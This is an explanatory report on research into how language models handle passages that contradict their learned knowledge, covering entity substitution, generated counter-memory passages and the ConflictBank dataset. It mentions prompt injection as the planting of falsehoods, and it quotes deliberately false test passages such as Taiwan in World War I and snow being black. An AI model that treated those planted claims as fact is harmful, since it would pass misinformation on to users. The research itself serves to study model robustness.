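# Testing language models with texts that contradict what they know

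## What happens when a text contradicts what a model has learned

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It also learns facts from that text, so it can answer many questions about history or geography without being given a source. It can also answer from a passage placed before the question. Usually the passage agrees with what the model has learned, so the answer doesn't show which of the two it came from. To find out, researchers have to use a passage that contradicts what the model has learned.

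*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that answer questions from documents. Its introductory example is a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, edited so that "Taiwan" replaces "Germany" throughout, with nothing else changed. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model answers "Germany", although the passage supports "Taiwan". That answer must have come from training, because the word "Germany" no longer appears in the passage. The model also answered "Germany" when given the unedited passage, but it would have done so whether it read the passage closely or ignored it.

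### Memory and context

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and any facts the model retains are somewhere in those numbers. The term parametric knowledge, or memory for short, therefore refers to what a model learned in training and can state with no text supplied. Nobody can look up a fact in the parameters as they would in an index, so the practical way to find out whether a model has learned something is to ask it.

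Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) gave closed-book questions their name in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They took three existing collections of questions, removed the documents that came with them, and trained T5, a Google model, to answer from the question alone. They compared this task to a closed-book exam, for which a student has to learn the material beforehand. A system that may search an encyclopedia is taking an open-book exam. A closed-book question is therefore one with no supporting text, and the model's reply is its memory answer. If the model learned something false, or something that has since changed, its memory answer will be false.

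Context is the text in the prompt, the input that the model receives. It may be a pasted article, the earlier turns of a conversation, or a document that a search engine found. The text answer is the answer that the context supports. In the Taiwan item, the memory answer is "Germany" and the text answer is "Taiwan".

A great deal of context now arrives through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds documents and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words each and joined two components. Given a question *x*, a retriever assigns each passage *z* a probability *p*(*z*|*x*) of being useful and keeps the top few. A generator, which is itself a language model,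 then takes in the question together with a passage and assigns a probability *p*(*y*|*x*,*z*) to each possible answer *y*. One version of the system combines them like this:

*p*(*y*|*x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z*|*x*) · *p*(*y*|*x*,*z*), summed over the top passages.

The passages enter the sum as *z*, but every term also depends on the generator's own parameters, so supplying a document does not stop the generator from drawing on its memory. Lewis and colleagues wanted it to use both the passages and its memory. Memory lets the generator fill in what the passages leave out. Unlike memory, the collection of passages is something people can inspect, and replace when the world changes, without training the model again.

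### Updates and falsehoods

That advantage exists only if the model accepts the new document. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of football's World Cup. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training data stopped before that match has the wrong champions in memory, and a user who puts the result at the top of the prompt would want the model to accept it. But a model that readily accepts what the prompt contains is also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants a falsehood there.

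The two cases have the same form. The test statement "The capital of Poland is London", which Fouilhé and colleagues take from earlier work, and the news about Spain are both sentences in the prompt that contradict the model's memory. The contradiction alone is not enough to determine which one the model should accept. That requires something more, such as a date, a trustworthy source, an instruction from the user, or the plausibility of the claim itself.

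Some researchers treat relying on memory and relying on context as separate goals. When the context may mislead, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) treats the model as an "oracle" and tries to strengthen the model's reliance on memory. When the context is accurate and memory may be out of date, it tries to strengthen the model's reliance on the context instead.

Others fix an order of priority. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, put relevant context first, the model's learned knowledge second and irrelevant context last. They count a context as relevant only if it logically entails an answer to the question, so a passage on the right topic can still fail. Write *M* for the original model, *M′* for the model after further training, *q* for the question and *c* for the context. The rule is then:

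- if *c* is relevant, *M′*(*c* + *q*) = *a*, where *a* is the answer that *c* supports;
- if *c* is irrelevant, *M′*(*c* + *q*) = *M*(*q*), the original model's closed-book answer.

Suppose a biography is edited to say that Roger Waters and David Gilmour were bandmates in the Rolling Stones, and a model is asked which group they belonged to. The rule requires "The Rolling Stones", although nearly every other text on the subject gives Pink Floyd. If the passage is irrelevant, the rule requires the answer from the model's memory, even if that answer is wrong. The rule is clear, but it makes no exception for a text that is relevant and false. Li, Rawat and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the rule to a longer ranking, with some sources above the model's memory and others below it. Researchers still disagree about which answer should count as right, and the choice affects how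 to interpret almost every result in the field.

### Kinds of conflict

The conflicts described so far are between a text and the model's memory. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these from two other kinds of conflict.

A context-memory conflict is the one in the Taiwan item: the supplied text contradicts what the model learned.

In an inter-context conflict, two supplied texts contradict each other. A search for the world champions might return an article from 2024, with Argentina as holders, and a match report from the 2026 final. These would conflict even if the model had learned nothing about football. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides such conflicts into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. The football example would be a temporal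 conflict. Some of the other types are much harder to spot because the contradiction appears only after several steps of reasoning.

An intra-memory conflict is a contradiction within what a model has learned, with no supplied text involved. It shows when the model's answer varies with the wording of the question. Writers disagree about whether the Nile or the Amazon is the longest river in the world. A model trained on both claims might answer "the Nile" when asked for the world's longest river, and "the Amazon" when asked which river is longer than all others. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this kind of conflict mainly to contradictions in the training data. It adds that experimenters have some control over a context-memory conflict, unlike an intra-memory one, because they can change the context.

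Some facts are more likely than others to cause intra-memory conflict. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes a set of test questions that separates static facts, which have one accepted version, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on point of view. The training data probably contains conflicting versions of temporal and disputable facts.

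The terms for these conflicts vary between papers. *ConflictBank* (2024), a large collection of test items, uses the term "embedded" for what this report calls intra-memory conflicts, and "retrieved" for conflicts introduced by a supplied text.

If a model's closed-book answer (the one it gives without a passage) changes whenever the question is rephrased, the model has no stable answer from memory for a passage to contradict. An experimenter who edits a passage to contradict one of those answers may then mistake this variation for an effect of the passage.

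### Changing the text

To identify what caused a change in a model's answer, researchers make a controlled change to a text, called a perturbation, and hold the rest constant as far as they can. The most direct perturbation contradicts a fact that the model knows, which shows whether the answer came from the text or from the model's prior knowledge. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) starts with a fact that the model states correctly with no context, such as the location of a well-known landmark, then edits a passage to give a different location and asks the model where the landmark is. A reply that matches the edited location counts as coming from the context, and one that matches the original counts as coming from prior knowledge.

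As a control, the same work includes short passages about people, organizations and places that do not exist. The model cannot remember them, and the experimenters check that it answers at chance level without the passage, so a right answer must come from the text. If a model reads these passages well but goes wrong on the edited ones, poor reading is an unlikely explanation, and interference from memory is a more likely one.

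A second perturbation introduces a false premise and marks it as false. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, use sentences that begin "If cats were vegetarians" and go on to what families would feed their cats. Given that premise, the right continuation is "cabbages". In a matching version, cats are carnivores, as in real life, and the right continuation is "fish". A third version leaves out the premise to show which word is more probable by default. They compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words in each version.

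This isolates the ability to reason from an assumption that conflicts with stored knowledge. The edited war passage in the Taiwan item presents a falsehood as fact, and one can argue about whether a model should go along with it. Here, the "if" means that the model doesn't have to accept anything false about real cats, and "cabbages" is the correct answer. But a model could also arrive at "cabbages" without understanding the "if", because "vegetarians" and "cabbages" tend to appear near each other in ordinary writing. Li, Yu and Ettinger check for this by keeping the opening about vegetarian cats and starting the next sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" the right word again.

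The remaining perturbation adds a detail, known as a distractor, that contradicts nothing and has no bearing on the answer. For example, if a baker fills four trays with six rolls each and the baker's sister is 31, there are still 24 rolls. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a set of school arithmetic problems on this principle in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. The problems isolate selection, which is the model's ability to leave irrelevant details out of the calculation. If a model solves the short problem but gets the lengthened one wrong, that counts as a failure under any view of when a model should trust a text.

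All of this depends on the added detail being irrelevant, which can be hard to guarantee. A sentence about a second baker might change what "how many rolls" refers to. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes two automatic checks. One confirms that the lengthened text still entails the original, and the other uses a language model to confirm that the inserted sentences are irrelevant. A passage can also share a question's topic without answering it. One question in the work of Li, Rawat and colleagues asks how British art has survived in Normandy, while the passage beside it uses nearly all the same words to describe how Norman art survived in Britain.

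### Running and scoring a test

A test of whether a model follows a text or its memory works roughly as follows. Researchers first ask the model questions closed-book, meaning without any supporting text, and record its replies as the memory answers. They then write or find passages that support different answers, and drop every question on which the passage and memory agree. Finally, they ask the remaining questions again with the passages in the prompt, and count how many replies match the memory answer, the passage's answer, or neither.

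The order of these steps can vary. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) starts from unaltered documents and keeps the questions on which a document contradicts the model. The closed-book step matters in either case. A model that has never learned who wrote a certain book will follow a passage that names the wrong author, but this doesn't show how it weighs text against memory, because it had no memory of the author. For this reason, Fouilhé and colleagues measure recall without any conflict.

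The usual summary of the counts is the memorisation ratio, which Longpre and colleagues define on the questions that a model answered correctly before the edit:

*M* = memory answers / (memory answers + text answers)

Suppose a model gets 100 edited passages like the one about Taiwan. It gives the memory answer 20 times, the text answer 60 times, and some other answer, such as "Japan", 20 times. *M* leaves out the other answers, so *M* = 20 / (20 + 60) = 0.25. It ranges from 0, for a model that always gives the text answer, to 1, for a model that always gives the memory answer.

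The formula leaves out the "other" replies, so a model with 5 memory answers, 15 text answers and 80 others also scores 0.25, even though the edits usually led it to neither answer. Reports should therefore give the three raw shares alongside the ratio. The ratio also doesn't show whether the memory or the text was correct. If the 100 passages corrected outdated facts, the first model gave 20 outdated answers, but if they contained planted falsehoods, it repeated 60 of them.

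## Finding a fact the model knows and writing a text that contradicts it

To count memory answers and text answers, an experimenter needs a fact the model has learned and a passage that contradicts it. Two studies established the usual ways of producing them. Longpre and colleagues edited existing passages, replacing the name that answers the question with another, as in the Taiwan item. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked each model for its own answer and then had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a different one. The new passages nearly always changed a model's answer, but the edited ones often didn't.

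The numbers from both studies are now out of date. The 2021 study tested T5 and RoBERTa, which are small by later standards, and the 2023 study used versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 from March of that year. The methods have lasted longer, and in September 2026 Fouilhé and colleagues still cited both studies as reference points for how to set up a conflict.

### Replacing the answer throughout a passage

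Entity substitution starts from an ordinary question-answering item, made up of a question *q*, its answer *a* and a passage *c* that contains the answer. The edit turns this item into a new one:

(*q*, *a*, *c*) → (*q*, *a′*, *c′*)

Here *a′* is the replacement and *c′* is the passage with every occurrence of *a* changed to *a′*. The question stays the same, and *a′* now counts as the right answer.

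A program can do this to thousands of passages, provided it can identify which answers are safe to swap. Longpre and colleagues used spaCy, a software library for analysing text, to find answers that are named entities and link each one to its entry in Wikidata, a public database. They kept people, dates, numbers, organizations and locations, and dropped questions with other kinds of answers. The answer's type lets the program replace one person with another. The Wikidata link provides the entity's other names and its popularity, measured by monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

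Four rules govern the choice of the replacement. In the example given, the question is whom you meet at the gates of heaven, and the passage says that Saint Peter guards the gates. People then rated between 80 and 100 examples of each kind.

| Rule | Source of the replacement | Who guards the gates | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | – | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
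| Alias | another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Popularity | a Wikidata entity of the same type, within a chosen range of page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Corpus | another answer of the same type from the same set of questions | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap | an answer of a different type from the same set of questions | the United Nations | 16% | not rated |

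To measure fluency, raters judged whether the new name was grammatical in context. To measure correctness, they read the question and the edited passage and highlighted the answer, which the researchers compared with the intended one. The raters missed the intended answer 9% of the time in unedited passages and 18% of the time after corpus substitution, so the edit accounts for only about half of those misses. Type swaps scored badly by design, because they test how a model handles nonsense.

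Some of the items behind these averages are strange. In one passage, the software replaced "Jordan" with "His Airness", a nickname of the basketball player Michael Jordan. It had evidently linked the country to the athlete, and because it changed every occurrence of the word, the passage now described "The His Airness River". Another edited passage gave the number of American farmers as "1000 sq metres", since a floor area and a head count are both numbers. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a follow-up to the 2021 study, also notes that the types are coarse and looks for better-matched replacements.

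### What the edited passages did to T5 and RoBERTa

Longpre and colleagues tested the reader, the part of a question-answering system that produces the answer after a retriever finds documents. Their main reader was T5, which generates its answer and so can produce a name that isn't in the passage. They trained one copy on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and another on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. During training, each question came with one passage from a retriever. For the test, they skipped the retriever and supplied a passage known to contain the answer, first intact and then edited.

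On the questions that a reader had answered correctly from the intact passage, the answers after corpus substitution divided as follows (the shares are rounded):

| Trained on | Tested on | Original answer | Text answer | Other | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | its own training questions | 20% | 47% | 33% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | new questions, answers seen in training | 17% | 47% | 36% | 27% |
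| Natural Questions | new questions, answers not seen in training | 1% | 61% | 38% | 2% |
| Natural Questions | NewsQA | 5% | 52% | 42% | 9% |
| NewsQA | its own training questions | 75% | 5% | 20% | 94% |
| NewsQA | new questions, answers seen in training | 41% | 7% | 52% | 86% |
| NewsQA | new questions, answers not seen in training | 17% | 13% | 70% | 58% |
| NewsQA | Natural Questions | 5% | 33% | 62% | 13% |

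On familiar questions, the reader trained on NewsQA gave the answer in the edited text only 5% of the time. The reader trained on Natural Questions gave it more often, but still in fewer than half the cases. Both readers returned the original answer much less often when it had not come up in training.

Later summaries often misreport these figures. Longpre and colleagues wrote on their conference poster that models repeated the original answer "29.5% of time" on Natural Questions, but 29.5% is the memorisation ratio, and they did so in only 20% of answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models in the 2021 study answered from memory 47% of the time, but 47% is how often they gave the answer in the text.

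After the edit, the reader models gave neither the old answer nor the new one in at least a fifth of cases. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers after corpus substitution. In 47.5% of them, the model produced something that was not in the passage. For example, it answered "the oiled bird" when the passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco". In another 17.5%, it copied unrelated words from the passage. A further 20% were recognizable forms of the original or substitute answer, but the scoring required an exact match, so "the astros" did not count as "the Houston Astros".

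Alias substitution helps separate the effect of a contradiction from the effect of editing the text. Simon Peter and Saint Peter are the same person, so swapping the names contradicts nothing, and either name is a correct answer. Yet the reader trained on Natural Questions gave neither the original name nor its replacement for 16% of its training questions, compared with 33% when the replacement was a different entity. Some of that 16% again comes from exact matching. The rest suggests that an unfamiliar name can change a reader's answer even when no facts conflict.

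Larger models returned the original answer more often. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models with 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On training questions and on new questions with familiar answers, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. They saw no sign of the rise levelling off, and the largest language models of 2021 already had far more than 11 billion parameters. People could reasonably worry at the time that progress would make models worse at accepting new information.

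Another experiment by Longpre and colleagues makes the trend look less inevitable, because a reader's reliance on memory depended heavily on how often its training passages contained the answer. In the standard setup, only 35% of the retriever's top-ranked passages did, so in most training examples a reader could do well only by answering without the passage. The researchers also trained T5 on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often. With the hundredth-ranked passage, the memorisation ratio on new questions reached 77%, compared with 20% for the top-ranked one. When they trained on passages that always contained the answer, it fell to 4%.

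To reduce memorisation, they added edited passages to the training set, with the substitute marked as the right answer. This made the set about a quarter larger. The memorisation ratio on the training questions of Natural Questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unedited questions with unfamiliar answers also rose, from 32.9% to 40.0%, and accuracy on NewsQA rose from 21.4% to 25.8%.

RoBERTa, the other reader, answers by selecting a stretch of words from the passage. It cannot answer "Germany" once that word has been removed, so its memorisation ratio was between 0 and 1%. Yet it still chose something other than the substitute in at least 15% of cases, and in 27% on NewsQA. Longpre and colleagues take this as a sign that conflict makes the model less certain. But RoBERTa can hardly answer from memory, so the result could equally mean that edited passages are harder to read.

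On questions close to those in training, T5 also answered with the substitute more often when it was famous than when it was obscure. With type swaps, the result depended on what was replaced. When a name replaced a date or a number, T5 returned the original answer at least 83% of the time, which offers some accidental protection against obviously false documents.

### Checking that there is a memory to contradict

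Longpre and colleagues kept a question if the reader answered it correctly from the intact passage. A reader can pass this filter by finding the answer in the passage, even if it wouldn't have known the answer otherwise. RoBERTa, for example, passes purely by selecting words from the passage.

This makes the low ratios in the table hard to interpret, because the reader may never have learned the unfamiliar answers it rarely returned. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises the same problem for queries with a ratio between 0 and 0.2.

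T5 could have learned an answer from general text (pretraining) or, later, from the question sets (fine-tuning). *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* argues that if the ratio is higher for answers that appeared in the question set, the memory probably comes from fine-tuning. Its results point to fine-tuning, as does the drop from 27% to 2% in the 2021 study. Much of the "memory" in these early experiments may therefore have been answers the reader had recently learned in fine-tuning, rather than the general knowledge people have in mind when they ask whether a chatbot believes a document.

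### Asking the model first

Xie and colleagues found out what a model knew by asking it before they wrote the contradicting text. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's PaLM2 and two sizes of Meta's Llama2. Most of their questions, such as who composed a certain opera, came from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata entries. They also used StrategyQA, 2,290 true-or-false questions that each require several facts to answer. Each question went through four steps.

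1. The model answers the question closed-book and adds a paragraph of background. The answer is the memory answer, and Xie and colleagues treat the paragraph as a written-out version of the model's memory.
2. A program picks a different answer, and ChatGPT writes a passage in support of it. This passage is the counter-memory.
3. A separate model checks both texts. Its task is natural language inference (NLI), which means judging whether one text entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open. An item survives only if the background entails the memory answer and the counter-memory entails the new one.
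4. The model sees its own background paragraph and answers the question again. If the answer has changed, the item goes.

In the second step, if the model answered a PopQA question correctly, the program takes an entity from another Wikidata entry of the same kind as the new answer and puts it into a template, which produced "Néma is the capital of Kingdom of France". If the model was wrong, the program uses the true answer. One model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, so the counter-memory supported the correct answer, Otto Preminger. For StrategyQA, the program reverses the model's true-or-false answer.

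The fourth step removed a modest number of items. On PopQA, the answer changed in 2.3% of cases for the larger Llama2 and in 16.6% for Vicuna-33B, an open model built on an earlier Llama. The other six models fell in between. On StrategyQA, the range was 0.7% to 7.3%. In one failure, GPT-4 answered "True" when asked whether you can only see hippopotamuses in Africa, then wrote a background paragraph that mentioned zoos around the world. With that paragraph in the prompt, it answered "False".

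The entailment checks removed far more. Vicuna-33B started with 14,267 PopQA questions and ended with 3,787. The checks removed about 5,000 because the model's own background did not support its answer, and nearly 4,000 more because ChatGPT's passage did not support the new answer. GPT-4 ended with 9,544. Xie and colleagues checked the NLI model by hand on 200 examples and found it 99% accurate, so most of these removals were probably justified. But the removals leave each model with a different set of questions, limited to those where its own background supported its answer, and this weakens comparisons between the eight models.

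It also explains why the data has a separate subset for each model. Xie, Zhang and colleagues released the data as ConflictQA in their code repository, *LLM Knowledge Conflict*. The name is ambiguous, because *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses it for a different benchmark, which sets passages of text against entries in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) introduces the similarly named ConflictingQA, a set of contentious yes-or-no questions with paragraphs that argue each side.

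### When a closed-book answer is only a guess

Xie and colleagues discarded "I don't know" replies but kept wrong answers, reasoning that a model's parameters store false beliefs just as they store true ones. This is fair if the wrong answer reflects a belief. But GPT-4 got 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrong and declined to answer only 0.5%. Since PopQA includes many questions about obscure people and films, GPT-4 must have been guessing at some of them, and a passage that corrects a guess doesn't contradict any belief stored in the model.

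The consistency check catches only some of these guesses. Xie and colleagues also found that models accept almost any coherent passage when it is the only one supplied, so a model will also accept the paragraph it has just written, even if it guessed the answer.

*Task Matters* (2025) applies a stricter test. It counts an answer as a model's belief only if the model gives that answer under every wording of the prompt and also rejects the alternatives when asked about them. The test always uses the model's most probable output, so random variation cannot explain a change in the answer. Some models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, and the test reduces this problem without removing it. *Task Matters* therefore treats the facts that pass as a conservative lower bound on what the model believes. Because the test is strict, it leaves out facts the model holds loosely, which may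 be the ones a document overturns most easily.

It is also possible to keep the wrong answers and score them separately, as *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) does in its study of conflicts across languages. Let *y* be the correct answer. The study defines two rates:

- stubborn rate = P(the model answers *y* after a contradicting text, given that its closed-book answer was *y*)
- persuasion rate = P(the model answers *y* after a supporting text, given that its closed-book answer was not *y*)

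Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with no text. It then reads a false passage on each of those 60 and still answers 15 correctly, so its stubborn rate is 0.25. It reads a true passage on each of the other 40 and answers 36 correctly, so its persuasion rate is 0.9. If it always gives either its original answer or the passage's answer, its memorisation ratio over all 100 questions is 0.19. This ratio treats the 45 answers that a false passage made wrong the same as the 36 that a true passage corrected.

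*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) skips the question-and-answer stage and asks models to label short statements about Czech and Slovak subjects as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The third label is useful because statements about invented things are unfamiliar but don't contradict anything. Larger models labelled the statements more accurately. If a model labels an altered statement factual, there may be no conflict to measure.

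### Clues that substitution leaves behind

Once Xie and colleagues had the models' memory answers, they could compare the two ways of making a contradiction on the same models. For substitution, they took each model's background paragraph and replaced the answer with a random entity of the same type. They gave the model the altered paragraph as its only evidence, told it to answer from that paragraph, and let it choose between the memory answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

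The models tended to keep the answers they had given from memory, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. The larger versions of Llama2 and Vicuna did so more than the smaller ones, as Longpre and colleagues had found for T5. In one example, "London" replaced "Washington D.C." to give the sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT still gave Washington D.C. as the capital.

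The edit removed the answer but left its surroundings in place. "USA's capital" and "Washington Monument" often appear alongside Washington in ordinary writing, so they make that answer more probable even though the sentence gives another. The monument's name also contains the city's name, which the program didn't change because it searched only for the exact words "Washington D.C." A careful reader might well conclude that the sentence contained a typing error. Xie and colleagues suppose that larger models are more sensitive to this kind of incoherence. If so, the rise with model size in these tests may partly reflect larger models' better reading.

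Generation avoids the problem because the writer chooses every detail to suit the new answer. Vivaldi composed the opera *Orlando finto pazzo*, and the background paragraph for the question about its composer mentions his violin concertos, the Baroque era and a premiere in Venice in 1714. If a program had simply swapped in Yasunori Mitsuda, a composer of video game music, the passage would have said that his opera premiered in 1714. ChatGPT instead invented details that fit Mitsuda, including a commission from a living director, months spent studying Italian opera and a premiere at La Scala in 2019.

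The models' preference for memory nearly disappeared when they were given generated passages. When two passages supported the new PopQA answer and none supported the old one, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM2, the highest of any model. The ratios on StrategyQA varied more, from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B.

Xie and colleagues also read 50 of the cases in which a model had resisted a single generated passage, and attributed 34 of them to the test item itself. Some passages contradicted common sense, such as one claiming that snow is black. In other cases the question gave away the answer, such as which sport "EuroBasket 1953" was about. In others the passage did not really contradict the model. For the genre of *The Fly*, the memory answer was science fiction horror and the counter-memory answer was romance, but a film can be both.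 The NLI check would not detect this, because it tests only whether each passage supports its own answer, not whether the two answers exclude each other.

The check could also let through a coherently written passage whose evidence contradicts its claim. One item in the final data claims that selfies are more dangerous than the plague, citing 259 deaths from selfies and 200 million from plague as evidence.

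### One passage on each side

A search engine usually returns evidence for more than one answer, so Xie and colleagues also gave the models both the background paragraph and the counter-memory, in random order. On PopQA the memorisation ratios rose, ranging from 43.0% for ChatGPT to 65.4% for GPT-4. They describe this as confirmation bias, the human habit of favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs.

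The rise alone doesn't establish a bias, because adding a passage that supports the memory answer should produce more memory answers. A model that treated the two passages evenly would score about 50%, and ChatGPT scored below that. The uneven cases are better evidence. Given one passage for its memory answer and two against, GPT-4 still chose the memory answer half the time (a ratio of 50.3%), while ChatGPT's ratio was 30.0%. With two passages on each side, all eight models scored above 50% on PopQA, and GPT-4 reached 75.4%.

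Shortening the evidence gave the clearest sign of unequal treatment. Xie and colleagues took ChatGPT's PopQA items and cut one of the two passages down to a bare statement of its answer. With both passages intact, ChatGPT chose the memory answer 42.7% of the time and the new answer 56.7%. Cutting the passage that supported the memory answer made almost no difference, with 43.9% for memory and 54.9% for the new answer. When they instead cut the passage supporting the new answer, ChatGPT chose that answer only 18.8% of the time. The supporting argument therefore mattered much only for the new answer. This is also some evidence that the model's closed-book answers were not mere guesses, since a guess would probably have needed more support.

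### Is the test measuring persuasion?

The shortening experiment also complicates the interpretation of the 2023 study. The model adopts the new answer 18.8% of the time after a bare statement and 56.7% of the time after a full passage, so the quality of the passage accounts for much of the result. Xie and colleagues had asked ChatGPT to make up supporting evidence that was "as realistic as possible". The passage on Néma cites an official government website, and the one on selfies cites a medical journal. A model that switches its answer after reading such a text may do so because it relies on whatever is in the prompt, or because the text is persuasive. Substitution adds no such arguments, so the change from edited to generated text altered both persuasiveness and coherence, and the two studies don't show how much each contributed.

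Entity substitution, however, is not a neutral baseline, because the sentence about London contains evidence for Washington. A model that answers "Washington D.C." may also be responding to the text. Testing how a model responds to a misleading article requires a text that resembles one, with reasons and sources. *ConflictBank* likewise relies on generated passages. Neither founding study controlled how believable the claim itself was, as opposed to the writing around it.

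Xie and colleagues also have some evidence that ChatGPT's skill as a writer was not decisive. In a pilot with 1,000 items, models accepted passages by ChatGPT and by GPT-4 at the same rate. This evidence is limited because models were already accepting nearly everything, so a better writer could hardly have raised the rate.

Their test with irrelevant passages is more informative. They gave models a Wikipedia passage that resembled the question but did not mention its subject, and included an answer drawn from that passage among the options. Llama2-7B chose the irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time and its memory answer 6.3%. The passage gave no argument for the irrelevant answer, so the model was probably just relying on the prompt rather than being persuaded by it. ChatGPT chose "uncertain" in 72.0% of cases and the irrelevant answer in 18.2%, so it may have been persuaded by the passage's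 argument in the main experiment. A low memorisation ratio can apparently have different causes in different models.

Augenstein describes a "coherent persuasion score" that measures how far a supplied context shifts a model's answers, and reports that it depends on the kind of fact as well as on the text. Altered contexts were more persuasive about facts that never change than about facts that change often, and how often a fact changes predicted the outcome better than its popularity did. A test that uses only birthplaces and capital cities could therefore overstate how readily a model follows a text about changing facts, which are the ones people most need retrieval for.

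## ConflictBank and its three kinds of contradiction

A document can disagree with what a model has learned because the document is false, because the world has changed since training, or because it is about somebody else with the same name. *ConflictBank*, which Su, Zhang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, has separate test items for each case. It combines the two methods of the earlier studies. A program swaps a name in a short claim, and a language model then writes a passage to support the altered claim. The collection is large enough that researchers can also use it to add contradictions to a model's training data.

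### From a database entry to a test question

Su and colleagues took their facts from a copy of Wikidata dated April 2, 2024, and kept the 100 most common relations, such as "worked for" and "received the award". They stored each fact as a subject, a relation, an object, and short descriptions of the subject and object, written (*s*, *r*, *o*, *s*<sub>d</sub>, *o*<sub>d</sub>). In the example in the *ConflictBank* preprint, the subject is Anne Hathaway, described as an "American actress", and the object is the Primetime Emmy Award. Templates turn this fact into a claim, "Anne Hathaway received Primetime Emmy Award", and a question, "Which award did Anne Hathaway receive?"

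A program then picks a replacement object, *o′*. It must appear with the same relation elsewhere in Wikidata, and Wikidata must not list it for this subject. Here it is the Hugo Award, a prize for science fiction. The same replacement goes into three altered versions of the fact:

| Version | What changes | Altered claim |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | *o′* replaces *o* | Anne Hathaway received Hugo Award |
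| Temporal | *o′* replaces *o*, with a future date added | Anne Hathaway received Hugo Award in 20 April, 2033 |
| Semantic | *o′* replaces *o*, and the subject gets a new description | Anne Hathaway (now an "American writer") received Hugo Award |

Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the new description and a passage for each claim, including the original claim. Each passage imitates a Wikipedia article, a book or a news report. In the misinformation passage, the actress wins the Hugo for her first novel, *Stellar Echoes*, and a real Hugo winner, N. K. Jemisin, praises it. In the temporal passage, she writes the novel in 2032 and wins the following year. The semantic passage is about another Anne Hathaway, a writer in a small New York apartment.

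The process started with about 11.5 million texts, four passages for each of 2,863,205 facts. The first filter removed refusals by searching for phrases such as "I apologize". The second used an NLI model to keep only passages that entail their claims, much as Xie and colleagues had done. This left 7,453,853 claim-passage pairs, the figure usually given as the size of the dataset. Nearly 2 million of them support the original fact.

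For the last filter, Su and colleagues trained a classifier on Xie's data to judge whether an altered passage conflicts with the original. Only 553,117 facts, about a fifth of the initial facts, still had a full set of passages after this step, and these became the question-answer pairs. The 7.45 million pairs of claims and passages met a looser standard, since each passage had to support its own claim but did not have to contradict anything.

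Five volunteers also checked 200 examples and found one doubtful. The altered claim in that example is that the engineer Daniel Rousse worked for the Technical University of Liberec, but in the passage he only earns his doctorate there and then works for his real employer in Montreal. Su and colleagues kept the example because they judged that this did not affect the overall conflict.

### Claims that can both be true

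The volunteers may have been generous, because many of the misinformation claims don't exclude the fact they are supposed to contradict, though they may well be false. An actress can win both an Emmy and a Hugo, and the passage supporting the Emmy also credits Hathaway with an Academy Award, which would be another correct answer to the question. Many of the templates have this problem, since people attend more than one school and work for more than one employer. One question asks which position somebody "currently or formerly" holds.

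Some templates also produce nonsense. In Wikidata, the relation "cast member" links a film (*s*) to an actor (*o*), but the template is "*s* is a cast member in *o*", which would give "Titanic is a cast member in Leonardo DiCaprio". *ConflictBank* does not report how many such claims passed the filters.

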